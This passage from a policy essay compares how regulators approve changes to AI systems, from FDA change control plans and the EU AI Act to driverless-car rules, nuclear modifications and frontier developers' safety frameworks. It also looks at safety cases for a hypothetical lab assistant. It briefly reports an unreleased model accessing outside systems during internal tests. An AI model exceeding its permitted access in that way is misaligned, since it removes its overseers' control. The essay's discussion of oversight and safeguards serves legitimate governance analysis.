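Now suppose the company retrains the same model to diagnose a second lung disease as well. The engineers use the same method and get excellent results, but the plan doesn't cover the second disease or set a pass mark for it, and the device would have a new use. The company would have to make a new submission, but could keep selling the existing version while the FDA reviewed the submission.

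Whether other updates are allowed would depend on the plan's wording. If a hospital buys a new make of scanner, the company may want to add that scanner's images to the training data. A plan that permits retraining on "additional scans" might allow this, but one that lists the supported scanners would not. The narrower wording seems better, because the FDA's reviewers would know which images they were being asked to accept.

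### How many devices have a plan?

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024. Only 28 (16.7 per cent) had a change control plan. Of those 28, 15 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. American companies made 17 of the 28.

For the other 140 devices, the manufacturer has to consider each change under the ordinary rules. The proportion of devices with plans may rise, since most companies with a device authorised in 2024 probably prepared their applications before the FDA finished its guidance. Some companies may also lack a plan because they do not intend to retrain their models.

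It is harder to tell how specific the plans are. Fibresolve's plan had numerical targets and a rule for subgroups, but one plan is not enough to judge the others by. The public summaries often omit even basic facts about testing. Of the 168, only 73 reported the patients' sex and only 26 their race or ethnicity. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain. But if a retrained model performs worse for women, an outside researcher would struggle to notice when the original summary doesn't say how many women were in the test.

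### When does the EU treat a changed system as a new one?

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Others are listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, education and law enforcement. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.

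Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that has undergone a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will go on using it (European Commission, *Article 43*). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

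Article 43(4) also has an exemption for systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider settled them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

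This description does not obviously fit Fibresolve, whose model stays the same until the company replaces it. A provider of a locked model could probably rely on the definition instead, which excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment. In either case, the provider must have assessed the change beforehand. A sentence saying that the company "may retrain the model from time to time" would hardly count as an assessment of what retraining could do.

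The Act is less clear about when an unplanned change "affects" compliance. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. That phrase resembles "may be increased", which the NRC dropped from its reactor rule in 1999. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements and nearly all retraining alters accuracy a little, so a literal reading would cover almost every unplanned update.

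EU product law suggests a more lenient reading. The *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, treats a modification as substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Under the guide, a company also does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect, so some new assessments would be fairly quick. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to apply the concept of substantial modification to AI. He suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical devices does.

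### Changing a hiring tool

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, a use the vendor has assessed. The retailer then reconfigures it to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, because the vendor didn't assess the new purpose, the new kinds of data or the new function.

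He then considers smaller changes, which are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- The retailer retrains it every so often on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its accuracy for different groups.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
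- The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the system with a newer one, which makes its predictions significantly more or less accurate.

Changing the settings does not alter the code or the model, but it could affect who gets an interview more than retraining would. If the vendor tested the system across the whole range of settings it offers, a retailer that stays within that range has probably not made a substantial modification. This is much less certain if the vendor tested only the default settings.

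Whether a change needs new approval depends largely on how much the vendor included in its initial assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because a broad assessment costs more at the start but leads to fewer repeat assessments. Whoever checks the first assessment has to reject vague descriptions of future changes, as with New Zealand's rail safety cases.

### Who checks the changed system?

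For most systems on the Annex III list, nobody outside the provider checks the first assessment before the system goes on sale. Under Article 43(2), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, the provider uses its own internal controls to assess systems in points 2 to 8 of the list. These points include critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. Biometric systems, in point 1, sometimes need an outside assessor.

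For a hiring tool, a "new conformity assessment" means the company checks its own work again. This is much weaker than a licence amendment for a reactor, which the regulator's staff must agree to. The company must still test the changed system, update its documents and take legal responsibility for the result, and a national authority can investigate later. Medical devices get more outside scrutiny, because an AI device counts as high-risk only if EU device law already requires an independent body to assess it.

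A substantial modification can also change which company has to do the assessment. If the retailer substantially modifies the vendor's hiring tool, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and has to carry out a conformity assessment, though its personnel department may have thought it was only adjusting some software. The retailer probably has neither the staff nor the technical information to do the assessment well.

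A provider can avoid these requirements, including the rule on substantial modifications, by deciding that its system is not high-risk, for instance because the system only does preparatory work for a human decision. An authority can overrule the provider, but only after it becomes aware of the system.

None of these duties applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

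Systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate transitional rules cover systems for public authorities. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely by leaving the design alone. This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements or to describe a significant change as a minor one.

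### Which changes to a driverless car need approval?

The AI Act has little direct effect on cars. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act relies on the existing laws for motor vehicles, aircraft and railways to incorporate its requirements.

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised some of the most detailed rules on changing a driverless car. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that companies must now submit a safety case to get a permit, whereas the federal road safety agency had only encouraged them to publish self-assessments, which did not need its approval.

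Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that already has a deployment permit needs approval before it does any of the following:

- makes the vehicle capable of a different level of automation
- makes it capable of driving on a different type of road
- raises its maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour
- makes it capable of driving in a different geographic area
- removes a restriction on the conditions in which it drives, such as snow or fog
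- adds a different make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

The company must submit an updated safety case and pay a fee of $3,275. For an ordinary car, it also needs at least 25,000 miles of testing in autonomous mode on public roads, half the figure for an original application. For a heavy lorry the minimum is 250,000 miles, of which up to 200,000 can be driven outside California.

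None of the seven changes is a change to the software itself. A company could replace the neural network that recognises pedestrians and send its cars out on the same streets without approval, but it would need an amendment to run them until midnight instead of 11 p.m.

The rules do more to require updates than to restrict them. A company must certify that it will provide updates at least once a year, or as necessary to improve safety. If it has sold or leased a car to someone else, it must not let the car drive itself on public roads until the car has the latest validated updates. The company decides whether an update is ready.

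California's list is easy to enforce, because a police officer can see that a car is out at midnight or on a motorway but can't see that it has a new neural network. Requiring approval for each software update could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault. But how easy a change is to see has little to do with how dangerous it is. If a car stayed on the same types of road, a company could raise its top speed from 45 to 60 miles an hour without an amendment, and at top speed the car would hit an obstacle with 78 per cent more energy.

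The speed rule does at least prevent a series of small increases from exceeding the limit. It measures each increase from the speed on the approved permit, so a company that has already added ten miles an hour can add only another five. Under the American reactor rule, by contrast, the baseline moves with each change.

California relies more on supervision after approval. Companies must regularly report collisions, system failures and other data. The DMV can ask for more information, restrict where or when the cars drive, or suspend the permit. It can suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys cars with autonomous functions that were not in its application, or after 30 days' notice if the company fails to report a change to the information in its application within ten business days. This reporting duty might cover some software changes, depending on how much the application said about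 the software.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies must refine their safety case throughout the life of the driving system. Companies submit a description of the case and of how the evidence supports it, but not all the evidence. A deployment permit has no expiry date. If a company never makes any of the seven changes and the DMV never asks for a new description, the DMV could be relying years later on a description of software that no longer exists.

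Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some of the new provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the next few months. The provisions may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the California branch of the Teamsters, a union which represents lorry drivers, has promised to challenge them in court, and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

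### Updates under UN and British rules

Two UN regulations come closer to treating a new driving model as a change that needs approval. They have been in force since January 2021 and apply in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's supervision. Regulation 156 covers software updates in general.

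Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates, which the authorities audit. Before each update, it has to determine whether the new software affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If so, it may need the approval authority to extend the approval or grant a new one before it releases the update. Otherwise it records its reasoning and goes ahead. A retrained model that brakes later when a car cuts in would probably need approval, because the authority had tested that behaviour, but a new colour scheme for the dashboard map normally would not. As under the American reactor rule, the manufacturer makes the initial decision, but an auditor has examined its method.

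A broader UN regulation on automated driving would require a safety case. It was due for a vote in June 2026 and could not enter into force before about January 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but its main authorisation scheme is not yet in operation. The government aims to have it working in the second half of 2027. The transport minister will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a named company will remain responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The minister will be able to attach requirements to an authorisation, and to vary, suspend or withdraw it. The detailed regulations will largely determine how much a company can change the software without seeking approval.

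### Adding AI to a nuclear plant

A nuclear operator that wants to use AI already has an approved facility, so installing the AI is itself a modification. In Britain, the modification goes through the operator's procedure under condition 22 of the site licence.

British operators classify a change by the worst outcome if it goes wrong. Suppose an operator installs a model that uses a cooling pump's vibration to predict when a bearing will fail. If engineers treat the predictions as extra advice and keep inspecting the pump every month, a wrong prediction does little harm, and the modification might go into a low class. If the operator stops the inspections and relies on the model instead, a failure the model misses could leave the plant without cooling, so the same modification could belong in the highest class.

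The same reasoning applies when the operator retrains the model, because changes to safety-related software are modifications under ONR's guidance. An operator could perhaps write one proposal covering a series of retrainings, with a test and a hold point for each, which would work much like a change control plan. ONR could still ask to review any retraining.

An American nuclear plant operator would apply the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. If it used the same model to monitor two pumps that back each other up, one error in the model might hide faults in both pumps. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure. Retraining could introduce such an error even if the original model had none.

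ONR has published a report on regulatory sandboxing and speeding up the safe and secure deployment of AI in nuclear installations. A sandbox lets companies and regulators examine a new technology together under controlled conditions, which can help an operator find out early what evidence it will need. The operator still has to follow the modification procedure to install the system at a working plant.

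### Can a plan foresee how a retrained model will fail?

The main objection to approving changes in advance is that nobody knows how a retrained model will go wrong. Engineers can list most of the ways a replacement valve might fail, but a retrained model can become better on average while becoming much worse for a group of patients that nobody thought to check.

An update could pass the overall test in a change plan and still make a device worse for some patients. In an invented example, a company tests its lung-scan software on 400 patients with a disease, 40 of whom were scanned on an old type of scanner. The original model identifies 80 per cent of both groups, or 320 patients. The retrained model identifies 306 of the 360 patients scanned on newer machines but only 20 of the 40 scanned on the old type. The update passes because the total has risen to 326, but the software now misses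 half of the patients with the disease at any hospital that still uses the old scanner. Testing patients scanned on the old type as a separate subgroup would have caught this, but checking only subgroups based on age and sex might not.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a test. Suppose that a model is slightly too poor to deserve a pass but has a one in ten chance of passing by luck. If the company trains seven such models and tests each on a fresh group of patients, the chance that at least one passes is

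1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52,

or slightly better than even. Testing them all on the same patients creates a different problem, because the company gradually learns what suits those patients. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the company to report its failures.

Schnurr describes another problem, where an update does exactly what its plan promised and still causes harm. A hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's risk from an operation. Other vendors' systems use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set the threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under its change control plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients.

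Suppose the update lowers a certain 80-year-old's estimated risk from 12 per cent to 8, and the ward system uses sensitive alarms for anyone above 10. The patient's alarms become less sensitive, though neither the patient nor the ward system has changed. Schnurr thinks the update, judged on its own, would probably not be a substantial modification. The vendor might not know about the ward system. The hospital is best placed to spot the problem, but only if it learns of the update in time to test the systems together.

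Supporters of change control plans can answer part of the objection by pointing out, correctly, that the FDA only has to approve a test that would reveal a model's failure, not predict how the model will fail. If the FDA reviewed each new version separately, it would rely largely on the same kind of test. A separate review does have one advantage, because somebody reads the actual results. An FDA reviewer might ask why an update helped so much less in some hospitals than in others, even if no plan had required that comparison, just as a reviewer might have questioned the steam figure at San Onofre.

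The other reply is that keeping the old model can also be dangerous. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that traditional approval does not suit AI because it assumes that the product will stay the same. The surgical white paper predicts that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks would delay useful improvements. A model can become less accurate when hospitals buy new scanners or start treating different patients, even if its software stays the same, and patients would suffer while a better version waited for approval. This is a strong argument for quick updates, but a weaker one for relying on each company's own tests. It is especially weak for a locked device like Fibresolve, because the company chooses when to release a new version and usually has time to show the test results to someone outside the company.

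Change control plans seem reasonable for repeated updates of the same kind, when the company has plenty of test data and can quickly return to the old version. They are much less suitable for new functions, or for systems whose output feeds other systems that the company has never tested. Even for routine retraining, the regulator could ask to see the full results of the first update under each plan before the company releases it. This would delay only that first update, and the regulator would learn whether the tests it approved work on a real model.

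There is little evidence so far on whether updates under these plans cause more problems than updates that the FDA reviews individually. Researchers could compare how often each kind leads to a recall or a serious complaint, but they would need to know when each company updated its model and under which route. The FDA could help by publishing a dated list of the changes made under each plan.

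## Who must agree when a frontier AI developer changes its safety case?

Usually, nobody outside the company has to agree. No jurisdiction appears to require a regulator to approve a safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) before the developer trains or releases it, so there is no approval to amend. Developers have some legal duties to publish and report changes, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Beyond that, the main constraint is the developers' own promises, which they can change.

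Most of those promises are in frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it then applies, whereas a safety case concerns a particular model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve and noted that developers may update them as they learn more about the risks.

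A change to the framework can matter as much as a change to the model. Suppose a framework requires a model's safeguards to withstand three months of attacks by expert testers, and a new model's safeguards fail after two. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, or it can lower the requirement to one month, which lets the model pass without making it any safer.

### Can a government already stop a release?

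The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary review scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

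Ten days later, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company attributed this to US export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system. He also points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which appeared to be limited to a few American companies at the government's request. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods and the special tier of trusted partners could become requirements that companies felt they had to meet.

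A government may be able to halt a model without having a system for approving changes to it. The operator of a licensed reactor knows roughly what the regulator accepted and can compare each change with it. Ball's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model released. A developer in that position can't tell which improvements would satisfy the government or which later changes would make it object again. The order makes this worse in one respect because the tests that determine which models it covers are classified.

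China probably comes closest to licensing. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must, in many cases, carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. But this process largely concerns prohibited content and does not require a structured argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe.

### What do the American state laws require?

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Most of its provisions start in 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following the same core template.

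Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control of the model.

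California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) lets a company modify its framework without anyone else's agreement. If the modification is material, the company must publish "the modified frontier AI framework and a justification for that modification within 30 days". New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) contain almost identical clauses.

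On the natural reading of the clause, a developer can release a model under a changed framework before it publishes the change. Suppose a framework requires two outside teams to test each model. On 1 March the developer reduces this to one, and on 5 March it releases a model that only one team has tested. It would have until 31 March to publish the new framework. By the day of release, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. A careful reader might notice the change from that report, but by then the public would already have the model.

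The developer must also publish a report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial. (The EU uses a similar phrase for high-risk systems but defines it differently.) The company writes the procedure that classifies its own changes, as a British nuclear licensee does under condition 22 of its licence. ONR can insist on approving the licensee's procedure, but no Californian official has that power over the developer's.

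California also sets no minimum standard. An analysis written for the California State Assembly observed that an earlier version of the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for developers' plans. The enacted clause requires a justification but sets no standard for its quality. A company could comply by explaining that it had weakened its framework because its competitors' frameworks were weaker.

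The duty to comply still has some force, even though the law makes it fairly easy for a developer to withdraw a promise. If a developer kept the two-team rule in its framework but used only one team, it would be breaking the law, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

These duties are weaker before release. California counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, so a company can train a model and use it internally without publishing a transparency report. It must instead send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

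### Would audits or minimum standards make a difference?

Illinois goes further than the other two states. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its requirement to follow its own framework. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, calls this a first for an American state AI law. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

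A new framework does not need the auditor's approval, and because audits are annual, the auditor may find a problem long after the release it affected. A developer that broke its own testing rule in January might not have to explain this publicly until the following year.

Industry groups and some politicians objected to the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Republican leader in the state senate saw nothing in an early version to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could do the work. A representative of TechNet, an industry association, still worried that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This objection is stronger when the developer's framework is vague. An auditor can easily check whether two teams tested a model, but will struggle to check whether the company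 applied "appropriate" safeguards. The audit might therefore encourage developers to write vague frameworks, which would also make later changes harder to detect.

New York may eventually do more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act. However, the final act is weaker than the version the legislature first passed. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it drops the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

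One New York bill would require annual checks by a third-party verifier, who would also identify where a framework needs more clarity and detail. Another, introduced in May 2026, would require the state to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Minimum standards would probably limit revisions more than audits would. A developer could still rewrite its framework without permission, but the new version would have to meet the standards. An audit alone would show the public only whether the developer had followed its latest framework.

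### How does the EU code treat changes?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a model report and gives it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify accepting the remaining risks, describe the safety margins and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, though the code does not use the term.

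The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists two triggers in OpenAI's version of this commitment: further training that changes what a model can do and new integrations that increase the risk. OpenAI also reconsiders the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

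Suppose a report concludes that a model can't run chemistry experiments because it has no access to laboratory equipment, and the developer then wants to connect the model to software that controls such equipment. Under the code, the developer must reassess the risk and update the report before making the new version available. It then has five business days to give the updated report to the AI Office, but does not have to wait for a reply.

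When the developer changes the framework itself, it records how and why it made the change and sends the new version to the AI Office, also within five business days. Unlike readers of a Californian framework, the AI Office normally receives the document without redactions.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce the risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like ONR, the Commission can choose when to intervene, but it may not read about a change until thousands of people are using the model.

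### How do the duties compare?

At the White House on 29 September 2026, the leaders of six AI and chip companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, criticises the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. The accord's row in the table therefore differs from the others.

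| Rules | Developer changes its framework | Developer changes a model | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Sends the new version and reasons to the AI Office within five business days | Updates the model report first, if a deliberate change materially undermines the old justification | Commission can investigate, fine, restrict or recall |
| California | Publishes the new version and reasons within 30 days | Publishes a report by release, if the modification is substantial | Attorney general can seek penalties |
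| New York, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Financial services department can make and enforce rules |
| Illinois | Same as California, from 2028 | Same as California | Annual independent audit, from 2028 |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Outside auditors, on a voluntary basis |

None of these arrangements requires approval of a change. Tam reports in *United States*, an overview of the American rules, that several bills in Congress would require audits and testing before release or let the government suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

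### How have developers revised their commitments?

Anthropic made one of the most disputed revisions in May 2025. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with those protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had covered theft by employees in general, but the revision excluded those who already had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

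The narrower standard is arguably reasonable, because people who need access for their work are much harder to stop than outside hackers, and a company could sensibly leave that problem to a higher level of security. Critics mainly objected to the timing. A standard does little to constrain a company that can relax it just before a model has to meet it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old one. An independent reviewer might have accepted the change, but would probably have asked first whether Anthropic would have met the old standard. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, but the model would already have been on sale by that deadline.

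In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not necessarily pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Critics replied that the pledge was valuable because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive.

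The two sides disagree mainly about what a pause by one company would achieve. Anthropic's argument is strong if competitors would overtake a company that paused, but if a pause would put pressure on them or on governments to act, Anthropic has given up something useful. Either way, Anthropic alone decided that its circumstances justified withdrawing a central promise. Reports on risk can inform the public, but unlike a pause, they do not prevent the company from creating a more dangerous model before it can control that model.

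When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce this publicly. A company could defend such a clause by arguing that its own restraint protects nobody once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. But if several developers adopted it, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

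In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its compliance with California's law and the EU Act. The company says it will update this document as its processes and the rules change. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. This division might make some promises easier to withdraw. If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as the legal "frontier AI framework", OpenAI could drop a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without triggering the modification clause. California's definition is broad enough to cover both documents, since it includes any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, but a court might have to settle the question.

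Some revisions make commitments stricter. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests, OpenAI tightened its controls and began another rewrite of its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one type while strengthening its safeguards. The pause worked like a hold point, but OpenAI both imposed it and decided when to release it.

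Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that reached certain dangerous capabilities, and in September 2025 it extended its framework to apply such reviews to large-scale internal use. This is a meaningful improvement because a model can do harm before release, although company staff still make the decision. The change also shows a disadvantage of requiring approval for every revision, because Google DeepMind might have had to wait months for permission to add this safeguard.

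### Who would approve a safety case under the new proposals?

Several company leaders now want the government to have more power over model releases. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

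Anthropic later circulated a draft bill that would give the government a much narrower power. It could block a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a threat to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes the company as saying the bill would also require developers to test their models and publish the findings.

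This power is for stopping a disaster and would do little to control gradual changes. Suppose a developer removes a safeguard, and an evaluator estimates that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A reactor operator would normally need approval before making a change that made an accident ten times as frequent. Under the draft bill, the developer could probably go ahead, because a threat with those odds would be hard to call imminent. A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

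Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed something closer to prior approval. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body funded by the companies, backed by the US government and run by a board with an independent majority. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI broadly welcomed the idea, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block models. Under either proposal, someone would have to decide how much a developer could change a model after it passed.

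OpenAI has also moved towards supporting regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced on the company's behalf that it wants Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. That month, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would be more demanding than a test before release, because a model's abilities can change during the run. It would also raise the question of revisions almost immediately. If a half-trained model turned out to be better at hacking than its safety case assumed, the developer would need a new argument before continuing. The requirement would add little independent control if the developer could approve that argument itself.

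### Should each change need approval?

The strongest reason for prior approval is that nobody can repair a large enough catastrophe afterwards. The Common Dreams article points out that when a chemical plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay at least some of the victims, but no fund could cover a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies describe. Its author therefore wants licensing and independent testing before deployment. Developers' revisions also support prior approval, because they show that companies change their commitments when these become inconvenient, sometimes for good reasons.

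However, a general-purpose model can affect so many activities that one regulator may be unable to judge it. Ball makes this objection to licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He adds that licensing would concentrate too much power in one body, which both the industry and its opponents would try to influence, and he doubts that the US government has the necessary staff. There is also no settled method for such staff to apply. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate on safety cases for frontier AI as still "nascent".

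The number of changes is a more practical problem. If a developer alters a model's safeguards once a week and each review takes 30 days, it will have four more changes waiting when it receives the first decision. Some may be urgent. When somebody finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer should block that method the same day.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models, which would avoid some of these difficulties. It argues that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A regulator that approved only the model could miss a change to either. One that examined how the company manages all its changes would be more likely to catch both. As with the NRC's proposed approval of programmes for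 checking reactor models, though, a company could follow a good procedure and still be wrong about a particular change.

The arguments about volume and urgency apply mostly to routine updates and repairs. They are much weaker for a decision to relax a framework, which a company makes perhaps once or twice a year and can usually plan. At present, developers in California can relax a framework first and explain within 30 days. Without setting up a licensing body, legislators could require them to publish the new version and their reasons 30 days before relying on it, with an exception for changes that only add protection. Employees, outside researchers and officials could then object while the old version still applied. The developer would still make the final decision, but it could no longer lower a standard a week before a release without notice.

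## How can one tell whether a change to an AI model breaks its safety case?

The first step is to work out which claims in the safety case the change affects. This is easy when the change contradicts a claim, for example if a developer claimed that a model had no internet connection and then gives it one. It is much harder after retraining, because the developer can't tell from the claims themselves whether they are still true and has to test the model again. A safety case can also fail when the developer has changed nothing, if someone outside the company discovers a new way to attack the model.

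### Which changes matter?

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to research laboratories (the company and its figures are invented). The main hazard is that somebody uses the assistant to make a biological weapon. The company's safety case argues that the assistant is very unlikely to give anyone substantial help with this, based on four claims:

- Ability: without outside tools, the model can't guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Biologists tested the current version on 400 tasks.
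- Tools: the assistant can't search the internet or run other software. An engineer checked its settings.
- Filter: a separate program blocks at least 99 per cent of dangerous answers. Testers tried to get past it with 2,000 requests.
- Users: only registered laboratories have access. Staff read every conversation that the filter flags, and can close an account within a day.

Six kinds of change could undermine these claims.

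| Change | Claims in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, after retraining | Ability, filter | The biologists tested the old weights, and the new model may word its answers in ways the filter misses |
| New tools | Tools, ability, filter | The assistant can now find information that the model lacks |
| Longer autonomy, such as eight hours of unsupervised work instead of ten minutes | Ability, users | The assistant may finish in many small steps a task it failed in one answer, before staff see anything |
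| Altered safeguards, such as a less sensitive filter | Filter, users | More dangerous answers get through, and staff see fewer of them |
| New users, such as the general public | Users, filter | More people will try to get past the filter, and the company knows less about them |
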